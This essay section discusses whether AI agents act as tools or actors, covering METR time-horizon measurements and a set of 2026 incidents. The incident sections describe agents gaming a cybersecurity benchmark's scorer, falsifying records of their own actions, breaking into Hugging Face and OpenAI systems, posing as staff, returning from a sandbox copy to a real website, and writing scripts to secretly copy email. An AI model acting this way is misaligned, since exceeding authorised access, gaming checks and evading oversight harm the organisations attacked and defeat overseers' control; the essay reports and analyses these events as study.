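Until about 2024, people debating whether AI was a tool or an actor had few real agents as examples. By the end of 2026, companies were leaving agents to work unsupervised for hours or days, and some agents had broken into computer systems that nobody had told them to access. These events are good evidence about autonomy and goal-directedness, but much weaker evidence about independent interests, which matter most to Buterin's claim.

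### From chat to unsupervised work

In 2023 most people used a language model by typing a question and reading the answer. In October 2024 Anthropic released a test version of Claude that could operate a computer by looking at screenshots and issuing commands to click and type. It was slow and made many mistakes. OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, an agent that could fill in web forms and order groceries but handed control back to the user for passwords and payments. Both companies released coding agents in the first half of 2025. A programmer could give one a bug to fix and return later to find that it had edited the files and run the tests.

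The best-known measure of what agents can do alone is METR's time horizon. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model with a 50 per cent time horizon of four hours succeeds in half its attempts at tasks that take a skilled person four hours, though the model may finish them in 20 minutes.

METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve on which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A simple version is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and b sets how steeply the curve falls. If h is four hours and b is 1, the model's chances are:

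- **One-hour task:** 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 80 per cent
- **Four-hour task:** 1 / (1 + 1) = 50 per cent
- **Sixteen-hour task:** 1 / (1 + 4) = 20 per cent

An employer who needs the work to be right four times out of five could therefore trust this model only with tasks of about an hour or less.

| Model | Date | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Released February 2025 | 1 hour |
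| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Released November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first three values come from METR's table of January 2026. A correction in March cut the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled about every 3.7 months. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it then had. If hardly any tasks take people longer than two working days, the test can't distinguish a model with a 20-hour horizon from one with a 40-hour horizon.

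The individual time horizons are also rough. METR treats the average time of the people who succeeded at a task as exact and leaves out those who failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting the failures would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from 5 to 28 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but it could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler had no data to test.

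Equal multiples of task length don't always represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that a task that takes people half an hour was barely harder for AI than one that takes two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the early part of METR's trend less impressive and the rise since early 2025 more impressive.

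### One long task, and the case against the charts

In July 2026 a single engineer ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser, using about 50 agent workflows. Porting a program means rewriting it in another language or for another system without changing what it does. Nobody can read code as fast as 50 workflows can write it, so on Feng and colleagues' scale the engineer was probably closer to an approver or observer than a collaborator. But a person still chose the aim the agents worked towards, so agents can be highly autonomous and remain tools in Buterin's sense.

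Porting also suits agents unusually well because the old program defines what the new one should do. Software can run both on the same input and compare the results. A team designing a new product has no older version to compare it with, and may not learn for months whether it made the right choices.

METR tried to test this kind of judgement in November 2026, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented new results for public models and warned that the models' abilities were getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models continued to improve exponentially at some tasks but remained weaker at judgement than at coding. When asked to design new tests of AI, the models produced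 nothing that METR's staff considered useful, and they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and said the results didn't surprise him.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further, arguing that agents are far less capable in real work than METR's chart suggests. He uses data from OpenAI and Google about how their own staff use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly than it would have on METR's trend. Naam attributes this to benchmarks favouring tasks with a clear pass or fail, whereas real work is messier. His argument is a good reason to doubt that an agent with a 16-hour horizon can do two days of anybody's job. But staff decide which tasks to hand over, and if they give agents harder ones as the agents improve, progress will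 look slower than it is.

Help Net Security reported in September that people had intervened in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed. Companies have adopted agents gradually. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit had stayed at 37 per cent.

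All this fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that technology spreads slowly. But the most serious incident of 2026 began inside an AI company, so slow adoption elsewhere did not prevent it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for download. The main accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups. The second report examines about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and wrote.

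OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a particular weakness, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be broken into in the intended way, and 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, meant each to work alone, and gave some of them enough computing time to run for days. About 95 per cent of the agents later involved in the attack used an unreleased research model, and most of the others used the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

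On 8 July an agent concluded that its task was impossible and left a request for help in a shared store of software, where other agents could read it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted replies or messages of their own. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it, and submitting that flag would have earned them a pass. But some agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym, which led them to expect that a scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to get round this check, which OpenAI's version did not include.

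Some agents tried to replace the target software with an easier version, and others tried to learn how the scorer worked or to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found entries falsified by agents in about 7 per cent of the records they studied. As far as the investigators could tell, these were all small tests. The agents also divided up the work, and one issued hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the message board while it was active.

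The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. On 10 July an agent found working login details exposed on the internet. The next day agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 eventually took part. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90 per cent joined in. The agents obtained some private data and the credentials for several internal systems. Most of those leading the attack stopped running early on 12 July, and the investigators couldn't determine why. Hugging Face shut out the others on 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

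Agents then turned to OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI discovered what had happened through a security alert that day and announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible.

OpenAI could have discovered the problem much earlier. Agents had been leaving one another messages during training since May, and one OpenAI team noticed some of this by the end of the month. But the people who dealt with a related failure in early July didn't realise what the messages meant. They rebuilt the software store, which happened to erase the messages, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that OpenAI failed to act on.

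### What the agents were trying to do

Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during the hour when it gained the most recruits. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To get information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To gain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
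| To explore whatever was available | 44 |
| To carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| To reset the target software | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

These figures are approximate. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and didn't have time to check the classifications. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for their analysis, even though agents using the same model had taken part in the attack.

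The agents' actions are better evidence than their written reasons, and they easily pass the test of goal-directedness that Kenton and colleagues proposed. A system with a fixed habit of submitting flags would have submitted the correct one as soon as it found it. The agents held back because they expected a plain submission to fail, and they looked for something that would work. After OpenAI erased the first message board, agents found another way to communicate. They adapted their behavior to what they expected it to achieve, even though one of their main expectations was wrong.

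The agents were apparently trying to pass the test rather than do the task as OpenAI had set it. Their instructions were to use only the specified weakness. Agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task, and one continued anyway, explaining, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few withdrew on ethical grounds. Another agent vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this manipulative, even though the agents involved were already using a computer they had broken into. Wijk and colleagues found at most six agents that considered alerting a person, and none tried to.

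OpenAI traces much of this to training. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their environment, and the training procedure rewarded some of this behavior. Hägele and colleagues had expected errors to become systematic if developers rewarded the wrong thing, and that seems to have happened here. OpenAI illustrates the problem with the boat-racing AI, but the agents in July also got out of their environment, which the boat-racing AI did not do.

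### Other incidents in 2026

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Days later, the UK AI Security Institute's report on 122 test runs became public. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* that agents from both companies had taken unauthorised actions and had tried to trick a person into running malicious code. The attempted trick is worrying because the agents at OpenAI had rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people; Wijk and colleagues found that they mostly tried to fool automatic checks.

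denar.mk's *Повеќе од 1.200 AI агенти создадоа тајна соба за разговор* mentions a case from June in which an OpenAI agent allegedly gained access to non-public data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a forensic investigation to find out whether other government systems were affected. The article relies on reporting by Science Focus, so this is second-hand. It also describes an agent that couldn't find a source for one of its answers, put a file on the internet, and planned to cite it as evidence.

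In September OpenAI abandoned its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that by then OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. That number is hard to interpret because an "incident" could be anything from a blocked command to a break-in.

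A case from October is more informative because its cause is clearer. Trajectory Labs, a research company, tested how agents would handle an impossible task. It asked them for the official answers to problems that didn't exist in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by Epoch AI, and repeatedly told them never to give up. About 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's real website for administrators' login details, according to andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*. Some posed as staff. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents noticed and went back to the real one.

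Epoch AI set up a hotline for the agents to contact its staff. In three hours, the agents sent 487 messages and made 36,411 requests to a test system Epoch AI had prepared for them. Trajectory Labs said the agents used Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though Epoch AI couldn't confirm this. If Trajectory Labs is right, this kind of persistence isn't unique to models trained by OpenAI.

On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent did this after a reset of its context, the text it was working from. Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* reports that the agent never ran the scripts or sent an email. OpenAI suspects, but isn't sure, that the behaviour was a side effect of training models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read.

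### Whether any agent had an end of its own

In most of these cases somebody had given the agents a task, and the harm came from how they pursued it. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been mapping out what it could do. But an agent that is given a task can also acquire a goal nobody assigned. OpenAI never told its agents to pass ExploitGym by any available means. They acquired that goal at least partly through training, much like the phone system that learned to keep calls short instead of solving customers' problems. The goal put the agents in conflict with OpenAI and Hugging Face without giving them any welfare of their own.

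The agents' goal was also narrow. Nothing in the two reports shows that an agent sought a high score in general, or that it would have attacked anything if its task had been easy. Two-thirds of the agents in the sample sought infrastructure or credentials, which is the pattern that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. But they sought these as a means to pass the test, and an agent with a solvable task would have had less use for them.

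Unlike the models that resisted shutdown in Palisade Research's tests, some agents on the message board agreed to experiments that were likely to end their own runs. This counts against the idea that the agents were protecting themselves. One volunteered to test a risky procedure, and its record stops immediately afterwards. Another worried about wasting the large amount of computing time it had left, but agreed to finish early so that the others could learn about the scorer.

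This willingness to help is the best candidate for a goal that the agents' tasks don't explain. Agents with different tasks shared discoveries that didn't improve their own scores, and Wijk and colleagues saw no sign of agents leaving the shared work to others. But OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate in teams, and it thinks they carried this habit into situations where it didn't belong. Many of the volunteers also believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they had little to lose.

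Even if it was only a habit, it is troubling because several plans for controlling AI rely on AI systems to watch one another, including Buterin's hope that people could defend themselves with AI of their own. Those plans would be much less reliable if the watchers tended to side with any agent they encountered. The investigators found a possible sign of this in their own work. GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose records it was reading, though this may have been simple credulity, which is common in language models.

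The email scripts are harder to connect with a task, but they are also weak evidence that the agent had a goal of its own. If it had wanted to steal email, it would presumably have run them. A model that has learned from thousands of descriptions of attacks might write an attack script out of context without pursuing any goal.

No incident up to late November 2026 therefore clearly shows an AI pursuing a goal that lasted beyond its task. But the evidence has a large gap. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI covered only events up to 13 July, so they didn't study why agents later took over part of OpenAI's own network.

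### Two explanations and what they predict

Each incident can be explained as badly configured software or as an early sign of an actor.

| Incident | Badly configured software | Early sign of an actor |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI set impossible tasks and didn't monitor them | Agents organised themselves, sought access and gave up their own chances to help others |
| Anthropic's breaches | The tests wrongly gave agents access to real organisations | Agents went through with attacks on real targets |
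| UK tests | In a security test, a person was one more obstacle | Agents tried to deceive a person without permission |
| Medicare data | A government system failed to keep an agent out | The agent took access that nobody had granted |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI had not finished teaching the model its limits | The model exceeded its limits even after the July attack had made this a priority |
| Epoch AI's website | Researchers told agents never to give up | Agents posed as staff and returned to the real site |
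| Email scripts | Training had an unintended side effect | An agent prepared to act in secret |

OpenAI has good evidence for the first explanation. The July tests lacked the safeguards OpenAI gives its customers. When it ran ExploitGym again with the software and standing instructions that ChatGPT uses, the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some cases. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

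But poor permissions explain only why the agents could break in, since an ordinary program with the same access would have stopped at the first impossible task. Safeguards that reduce misbehaviour a hundredfold may not be enough either, because companies run so many agents. If 3 per cent of agents misbehave without safeguards and 0.03 per cent with them, a company that runs a million agents would still have 300 that misbehave. In July, a message from one agent was enough to start the collaboration.

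The two explanations are also more compatible than they look. A reader of Planned Obsolescence, the blog where Cotra called the incident "a major warning shot", suggested that the agents were trying very hard to complete their task, and that hiding information and influencing the evaluator had become useful ways to do it. This is probably the best short description of what happened. By this description, the agents were actors in that they pursued a goal, but they did not have interests independent of any task.

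If bad configuration is the main cause, incidents should become rarer as developers monitor their agents, remove impossible tasks and reward agents for stopping when stuck. This should be true even as models become more capable. The remaining incidents should occur mostly in tests and training, and agents should abandon any access they have gained when their task ends. The October experiment fits this explanation well because the researchers had deliberately removed the option of stopping.

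If the incidents are early signs of an independent actor, better permissions will only delay the next ones. In that case, agents would start to exceed their authority during ordinary work that they could have finished honestly. They would also keep stolen access for later and try harder to hide from people than from automatic scorers. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who used to lead a team at Anthropic, expects models to become significantly better at concealing their actions within six to twelve months, according to denar.mk. That would make this explanation harder to rule out, because a lack of visible incidents could mean either that agents were behaving or that they were hiding their misbehaviour.

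Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that in six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. Such an attack would not settle whether AI is a tool or an independent agent, since agents pursuing a test score could do the same damage as agents with their own ambitions. It would show that the distinction matters less for safety than for deciding what AI is.

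People may also mistake ordinary faults for the actions of an AI. In November, faults disrupted Microsoft, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase and America's aviation regulator. The Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said a technology contact believed that superintelligence could be responsible. Investigators traced the faults to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity.

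Deciding between the explanations would require a different kind of inquiry from the brief one in August. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs produced the behaviour, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. A simple experiment would be to cancel an agent's task after it gained access it shouldn't have, and see whether it kept using that access. This would be hard to run on the model behind most of the July attack, because OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted it and says even its own researchers can't use it.
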